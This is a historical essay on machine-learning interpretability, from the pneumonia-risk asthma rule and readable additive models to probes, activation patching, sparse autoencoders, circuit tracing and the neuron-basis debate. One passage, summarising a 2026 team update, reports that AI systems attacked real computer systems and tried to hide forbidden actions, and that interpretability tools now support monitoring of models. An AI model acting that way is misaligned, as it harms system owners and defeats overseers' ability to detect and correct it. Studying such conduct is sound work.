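The project is now best known for a rule about asthma that doesn't appear in the 1997 paper, which mentions asthma only as an input. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule learner found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. What we know about the rule and the team's response to it comes from later accounts by Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original project.

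*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) explains how the rule learner worked. One program generated a large set of plausible rules, and another selected a subset that made the fewest serious mistakes. When the rules that applied to a patient disagreed, a vote decided the prediction, with stronger rules counting for more. When both kinds of mistake counted equally, the chosen rules classified 4,305 of the 4,352 test patients as low-risk, and 422 of those patients had died. When wrongly classifying a patient as low-risk counted 36 times as much as the opposite mistake, the rules classified only 1,419 patients as low-risk, of whom 14 had died. The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients classified as low-risk, so they preferred rules like the second set, although their overall accuracy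 was less than half that of the first.

In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalls that the team asked the doctors about the asthma rule at its next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients, often in intensive care, and this works so well that fewer of them die.

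Some invented numbers show why the rule was dangerous. Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die at home, but hospitals send them all to intensive care, where only 6% die. Of the other patients, 11% die in hospital. Hospital records reflect only the 6% and 11% death rates, so a model trained on them rates the patients with asthma as being at lower risk. If a hospital followed the model and sent 1,000 of them home, 200 would die instead of 60. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem, because the patients with asthma in those records also received intensive care.

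Both early papers state the assumption that a patient at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home, and that assumption fails here. Cooper and colleagues had no data on patients treated at home. They pointed out that the ideal study would randomly assign patients to home or hospital, which would be unethical.

Caruana notes that an insurer predicting deaths under existing care should take the pattern into account. The pattern becomes dangerous when someone uses the prediction to decide who gets that care.

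The doctors' explanation is plausible, but none of these papers tests it directly. The 2015 paper presents it as fact, while Caruana's 2017 account says "probably". Age could also have produced the rule, if patients with asthma were younger than the rest, but later models that adjusted for age found the same pattern. Poor record-keeping is harder to rule out, because "no asthma" in these data could also mean that nobody had recorded the patient's history, and staff may have recorded old conditions less carefully when a patient was close to death. Under any of these explanations, using the rule to send people home would be unsafe.

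### Why the team rejected the network

According to Caruana and colleagues, the project planned a clinical trial, and the neural network was a strong candidate because it was the most accurate model. The team assumed that the network had learned the same asthma pattern as the rule learner. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they had no way to know what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The team therefore chose models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the same asthma pattern, but someone could fix it by changing one weight.

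None of the accounts mentions a test of whether the network had learned the pattern. The researchers could easily have switched asthma on and off in the test patients' records and compared the network's predictions. Later evidence suggests that the predicted risk would have been lower with asthma switched on. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) analysed the same hospital data in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* and found that a history of asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, whatever type of model they used. For a patient with an 11% risk, the risk would fall to about 9%.

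The team could have switched each of the other yes-or-no findings in the same way, and might have caught more faults. But a network can combine findings, so a finding that raises the predicted risk on average may lower it for a particular group of patients. With 46 findings, there are 1,035 pairs and 15,180 sets of three to check.

Giving up the network may have sacrificed less accuracy than the 2015 paper suggests. The paper compares models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, the paper reports, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. These figures match a follow-up by Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, which used 2,287 other patients and counted severe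 complications as well as deaths. In that study, a set of 35 rules scored 0.851, not significantly worse than the network's 0.863. Logistic regression scored 0.828 with 1,200 training cases but dropped to 0.774 with 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables.

Asthma was available as an input, but none of those 35 rules used it, so someone who read only that rule set would have had no warning of the dangerous pattern.

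The 2005 paper also complicates the story that the team rejected the network, because it estimates that following a neural network's advice could save American hospitals about $1.5 billion a year. It calls this analysis preliminary and doesn't mention the asthma rule. The network recommended home treatment for 394 test patients, and only five of them died or had severe complications. But doctors had treated 132 of the 394 in hospital. The estimate assumes that these patients would have done just as well at home, the same assumption that the asthma rule had cast doubt on.

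### Additive models

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the original 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, an improved version of a method that statisticians had developed in the 1980s. Logistic regression gives each finding a single weight, so risk has to rise or fall steadily with age, for example, unless someone first divides age into ranges. An additive model learns a curve for each finding instead, and the version they used also includes some pairs of findings:

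log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one finding, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for a pair of findings. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and ten grids, few enough for a person to look at one by one.

Suppose a patient is over 85 and has a temperature above 41.5°C. The baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% risk. The age curve adds 0.35 and the temperature curve adds about 1. If everything else contributes zero, the total is −0.85, or a 30% risk. If the model reduced the odds by 20% for asthma, it would subtract 0.22 and lower the risk to 26%. A doctor who distrusts the asthma term can set it to zero, which brings the risk back to 30%, or replace it with a positive number such as +0.2, which raises the risk to 34%. The doctor can't determine the right positive number from the data, because they don't show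 what happens to asthma patients without the extra care.

Deleting asthma from the data before training would be less effective, because the model could then attribute some of the same benefit to related findings, such as wheezing, where it would be harder to notice. Caruana recommends keeping such variables during training and editing the model afterwards. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes the alternative of adding an input closely correlated with asthma and retraining. The new model would probably show that asthma itself increases the risk.

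The additive model showed the asthma pattern again, and it also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. Caruana believes that the network from the 1990s had also learned the chest pain pattern, and that nobody noticed for about 20 years because the rule learner, which had revealed the asthma pattern, produced no rule about chest pain.

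### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Caruana and colleagues begin their paper by saying that the most accurate models usually aren't intelligible, but their own results suggest that the trade-off can be very small. They tested the additive model on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which of nearly 300,000 patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| AUC | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
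|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Random forests and LogitBoost are hard to read because they both combine many small models. The table has no neural network, although the paper says that one had beaten logistic regression on the pneumonia data by about 0.02. That margin would put it level with or slightly ahead of the additive model. In 2025, Lengerich and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on the same data and found that additive models were about as accurate as neural networks.

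Even logistic regression can predict well. *Is Medicine Mesmerized by Machine Learning?*, a post on the statistician Frank Harrell's blog, describes a model based on common laboratory tests that predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.87. But in *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026), sparse models, which use only a few terms, were easier to explain than a neural network but less accurate.

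Hospital records suit additive models because each column has a meaning. A doctor could learn almost nothing from a curve for the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray. But even a model built on hospital records can have far too many terms for anyone to check carefully. The one that predicted readmission had 4,456, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six that added most to each patient's risk.

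### Who notices a fault?

The asthma rule was easy to catch because it contradicted what everyone on the project believed. A fault that made the model slightly underestimate a known danger would be much harder to spot.

People also readily explain away odd results. The additive model's risk curve jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest the first jump might reflect retirement and the second a change in how doctors treat the very old, though they admit such details could be accidents of the data. For cancer, the model gives the highest risk to the youngest adults, which they attribute to childhood cancers without testing the idea.

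Experiments give some reason to doubt that a readable model helps people notice its mistakes. In a 2021 study, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output. But seeing inside the model made people worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The participants weren't property experts, so doctors reading a medical model might do better.

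Lengerich and colleagues try to detect such patterns with less reliance on a reader being surprised by them. Their program searches an additive model's curves for sudden jumps and for places where the risk changes direction, since both can be signs that treatment has altered the outcome. In the pneumonia data, for instance, a creatinine level above 5 mg/dL, a sign of advanced kidney disease, goes with a lower risk of death. The 2015 paper printed the creatinine curve but didn't discuss it. The program would still miss the asthma pattern that started the discussion, because asthma is either present or absent and so has only two points, not a curve to search.

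## How later interpretability research used, missed or repeated this work

Caruana worked on the pneumonia project in the 1990s and was still writing about its asthma rule twenty years later, which is largely why people know about the rule. Most early readings of learned models had no one who kept writing about them.

### Why the early work lost its audience

These researchers worked in separate fields. Elman and Hinton wrote mainly for people who wanted to understand the mind, Towell and Craven for people who built expert systems, and Goldberg and Wilson for people who studied evolutionary search. An engineer was unlikely to hear how a psychologist had examined the inside of a network, and neither was likely to read about Goldberg's rules for controlling a gas pipeline.

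Interest in neural networks fell in the late 1990s as many machine-learning researchers moved to other methods, such as support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the widest possible gap. These had a clearer mathematical theory and no hidden units to interpret. Holland's classifier systems had already declined for separate reasons.

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) attribute the move away from extracting rules and trees mainly to network size. Larger networks contained more rules, and beyond a certain point the extraction methods no longer produced anything a person could follow. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had about 60 million weights, more than 3,000 times as many as NETtalk. Researchers turned to quicker methods such as saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel of an image affects the answer.

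Before 2012, as Mueller and colleagues point out, researchers usually built a new model for each study, and nobody else used it. Afterwards, many groups studied and reused the same few large models. Interpreting one of these well was much more useful than interpreting Hinton's family-tree network well, but also much harder.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because some of the old methods would still have run. TREPAN, for example, could have queried a network of any size. LIME, a later surrogate method, became very popular after 2016. By then such methods had an audience, which they did not have in 1999, when Craven and Shavlik complained about their field's lack of impact.

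### Two communities and one word

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the present field's name, "mechanistic interpretability", to Chris Olah, who coined the term and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about image classifiers. Olah wanted to distinguish this work, which explained units by their weights, from saliency maps, which many people had come to distrust.

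In 2021 the series moved on to language models. Specialists in language processing had been analysing the insides of neural language models since about 2016, and had held their own workshop since 2018. Many of the newcomers came from outside the field, or from outside machine learning. They were often drawn by the argument that language models might threaten humanity's existence and that understanding them could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some opposed academic publication because it might speed up dangerous research. Many of the language specialists didn't know this community existed. When the newcomers began publishing at conferences, the specialists complained that they were reinventing existing tools.

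Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic" in use. The narrowest covers only research that identifies the internal causes of a network's outputs, and the widest covers all research on interpreting AI. They note that reading lists in popular guides often begin in 2021 or 2022. A student who starts there misses the first five years of the language specialists' work and the work of Hinton and Elman.

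Their own history also covers almost nothing before the 2010s, but it does record that language specialists still use automata theory to analyse networks, as Giles and his colleagues did, and that the newcomers have begun to use it too.

### Where the histories begin

Other histories disagree about when interpretability research started. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, begin with deep learning. They compare the recent interest in the insides of networks to psychology's turn, in the 1960s, from studying behaviour to studying mental processes. They don't mention the 1980s, which is a strange omission because psychologists were then training networks and looking inside them to learn about mental processes.

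Mueller and colleagues say that the 1986 backpropagation paper by Rumelhart and colleagues "arguably represents the first mechanistic interpretability study", because Rumelhart's group inspected every weight and activation and checked whether the network's method matched human intuition. This fairly describes the work on the symmetry network but overstates the analysis of the family-tree network, since Hinton left most of its hidden units unnamed.

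Barez and colleagues start earlier still, with Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 study of what certain networks can and can't represent. They count Hinton, Elman, and Giles and Omlin as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, a name that came later. Including this work in hindsight doesn't show that anyone in the new field learned from the old one. Barez and colleagues say only that recent work on circuits "resonates" with the extraction of automata. They do claim a direct ancestor for sparse autoencoders, currently one of the main tools, but it is Bruno Olshausen and David Field's 1996 research on sparse coding in the visual cortex rather than rule extraction.

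A circuit, like an extracted automaton, replaces a large network with a small diagram of steps. But the automaton gives an answer for every possible string, while a circuit usually covers one narrow task. Giles and his colleagues tested their automaton by comparing its answers with the network's. Circuit researchers also remove parts of the network to see whether it can still do the task.

A history can also mention a work but leave out its lesson. Barez and colleagues report that a 2014 study of AlexNet by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus revealed that early layers detect edges. That study looked at the patterns that excite the units, but Lehky and Sejnowski had already shown with their shading network that such patterns can't establish what a unit is for.

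None of these four histories mentions learning classifier systems, Holland or XCS. Part of the reason is that all four are about neural networks. The name probably also makes the work harder to find, since searching the current literature for "classifier" turns up programs that sort data into classes. But the two subjects were closer than the omission suggests, as Farmer had argued in 1990. People who worked on classifier systems also had long experience of models whose parts can be understood one at a time but not together.

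### Tests that researchers invented twice

Between about 2016 and 2019, many language specialists used probes, small models that learn to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations must contain information about that property. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that researchers then also ran probes on random representations, and many methods seemed to extract more from these than from trained ones. Kolen had found much the same in 1994 with the clusters of an untrained network.

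In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check, training the probe on randomly assigned labels. A probe that can learn those may be memorising its examples, so its success on real labels proves little. Bullinaria had already done this in the 1990s by assigning his words to two groups at random.

The history of causal interventions is similar. In such an experiment, a researcher changes a value inside the network and measures what happens to the output. Mueller and colleagues give the standard formula for the effect of one part, z, on an input x:

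Indirect effect = m(x, with z at its normal value) − m(x, with z set to another value)

Here m is any measure of the output. The other value may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value z takes for a different input. Researchers call the last substitution activation patching.

A reviewer today would first ask for a patching experiment on the nationality unit in Hinton's network. The experimenter would ask the network for Colin's aunts, set the unit to its Italian value, and measure the change in the output unit for one of the aunts. If that output fell from 0.9 to 0.3, the indirect effect would be 0.6, and the network would clearly be using the nationality unit to choose between the families. If it fell only to 0.88, the nationality unit would still distinguish English people from Italians, but the network would hardly be relying on it for this answer.

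Mueller and colleagues write that interest in interventions had not developed by the 1990s, because networks were often small or simple enough to understand directly. The NETtalk literature doesn't support this. Mozer and Smolensky's 1989 relevance score is the indirect effect of setting a component to zero, measured by the change in error, with the sign reversed. Attribution patching, a current shortcut, uses the same approximation that they used to estimate the score quickly. Mueller and colleagues cite Mozer and Smolensky's paper only as an example of pruning.

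Mozer and Smolensky removed units mostly to make networks smaller, and didn't use removal to test claims about what a particular unit represented. Researchers began to do this regularly around 2017 and 2018, and Jesse Vig and colleagues popularised it for language models in 2020. Swapping in a value from another input is also an improvement on setting a unit to zero, which may put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use.

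### Dictionaries of features

Olah and his colleagues found that some hidden units (now usually called neurons) in image classifiers responded to things with no obvious connection, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. They called these units polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a particular combination of activations, called a direction, and these directions overlap. Superposition resembles the coarse coding that Hinton and colleagues described in 1986.

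Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). All three concepts change the first neuron's activation and two change the second's, so neither neuron can be labelled with a single concept.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the concepts again. It turns the layer's activations, a, into a longer list of features, f, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

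f = ReLU(Wa + b)

â = Df + c

Training adjusts the weights W and D and the biases b and c to minimise the squared difference between a and â, plus a penalty on the total size of the features. The penalty keeps most features at zero for any given input. Researchers then try to name each feature from the inputs that activate it.

Suppose the autoencoder in the example has no biases and three features, each using one concept's direction for both reading and rebuilding the activations. When only the second concept is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). Multiplying these by the three directions gives about −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros. Only the second feature is active, and it rebuilds the activations exactly. When the first two concepts are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the feature values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The right features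 are active, but they rebuild a pattern only half as strong as the original. The method therefore depends on few overlapping concepts being present at once.

By mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of weights, and several old problems came back.

The features change when the autoencoder is trained again. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, starting from different random weights, and only 30% of the features were shared. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had also failed to match the units of one NETtalk with those of another. Because Paulo and Belrose analyzed the same network each time, rather than two different networks, the differences they found came from the method of interpretation.

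The researcher also has to choose how many features the dictionary will have. With a larger dictionary, a feature for a broad topic often splits into several narrower ones. Patrick Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that the features of large autoencoders often break down into combinations of simpler ones, so a larger dictionary doesn't necessarily reach basic units that can't be divided further. A feature for Einstein, for example, could be rebuilt from features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Dictionary size has the same role here as q, the number of intervals, had in extracting automata. Kolen objected that the complexity an observer finds may come from the observer's own categories, and his objection has some force here too.

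A dictionary can look accurate and still miss a lot. Researchers test one by running the model on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals and measuring how much worse it predicts the next word. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders then available into a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. This was hard to see in published scores, which gave the loss, a measure of prediction error, on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same on that scale as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, but it undoes far more training. A fidelity of 95% can mislead in the same way. Later autoencoders may do better, but the point about the scale still holds.

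### Tracing a circuit

Researchers use circuit tracing to study how a model's features combine to produce an answer. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of it in 2025. They trained a dictionary of features that could stand in for the model's neurons, giving them a replacement model whose parts they could label. For one prompt at a time, they calculated how much each active feature added to later features and to the output, and drew the strongest links as a graph. Each link is essentially an activation multiplied by a weight, which is how Sanger defined a contribution in 1989.

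In Ameisen and colleagues' tests on an 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next word as the original about half the time. TREPAN's trees matched their networks much more often, although it is easier to agree on one of two answers than on one of many thousands of words. To close the gap for a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an unlabelled error term containing whatever the features failed to rebuild. The graph then reproduces the model's answer exactly, but some of the computation may happen in that error term.

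They therefore test the graph on the original model by suppressing or boosting a feature and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Craven and Shavlik had no equivalent test for a tree. In a companion paper, the team reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

### Moving away from complete explanation

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the past year. Its main goal had been to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how those work together. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*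 as a change from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems directly.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is going well. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

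The Jacobian lens lists concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. It estimates how small changes in the activations at one layer would affect the model's later output, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters, makes a separate estimate for each and largely discards the clusters that give poor results. Bullinaria's plots of "give" and "pint" relied on the same basic idea, since he used the network's later weights to determine which differences between activations mattered. Neither method explains how the network produced the activations.

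### The case for going back to single neurons

Some researchers think the field gave up on the larger goal because it was analyzing networks in terms of the wrong parts. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that people can read a network's own neurons. Cammarata, who is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked with Olah on the image classifiers that led many people to believe neurons couldn't be read.

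The essay compares recent results with two from 2023. In a small language model that Anthropic studied, the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 for readability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons readable by its most generous measure. After a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, a newer model, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, tens of millions of times the size of NETtalk.

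Cammarata thinks a neuron can seem to detect unrelated things because it grows by generalising. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would miss the connection. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have. He also retrained the same kind of image classifier with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were readable, but he says 99 to 100% are in the new one.

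Berkeley's group and Piercey and Dawson had a small version of this argument in the 1990s, over the bands in single units. The answer depended largely on what counted as one concept, and it still does. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages vary with what one counts as a concept and how many weak activations one includes. Hinton had already made this point about the language of description, with the example that a V shape counts as a single concept once somebody has thought of it.

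Hinton could look for names by studying a diagram of six units. Nobody can do that for millions of neurons, so researchers now use language models. In the 2023 OpenAI project, one model read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a description of it. A model then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the description was scored by how closely the predictions matched the real activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, uses AI agents to write the descriptions and concludes that neurons are sparse, can be described concisely and behave predictably. Early researchers had no such tools and couldn't have attempted readings on this scale.

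An automatic description of what activates a neuron can still miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from a version of Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both in a passage about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but its automatic description doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs if judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both passages. This is Sejnowski and Lehky's distinction between a neuron's receptive field (its inputs) and its projective field (its outputs).

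Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, as earlier experiments that damaged NETtalk would suggest, but those neurons generally represented something related to the fact. They report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen for what they respond to and contribute detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

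Critics doubt that any of this amounts to understanding a model. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure doesn't strictly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because researchers could label most of a model's neurons and still not know how they work together. Similarly, Goldberg could translate any rule in his system but couldn't predict what the whole population of rules would do.

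The number of neurons that work together is large, and it grows with the model. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer of one model, about 8%, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same rise in error. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each word or part of a word fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5in the largest. But the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had an accurate label, explaining one word of the largest model's output would mean combining about twenty times as many labels as for the smallest.
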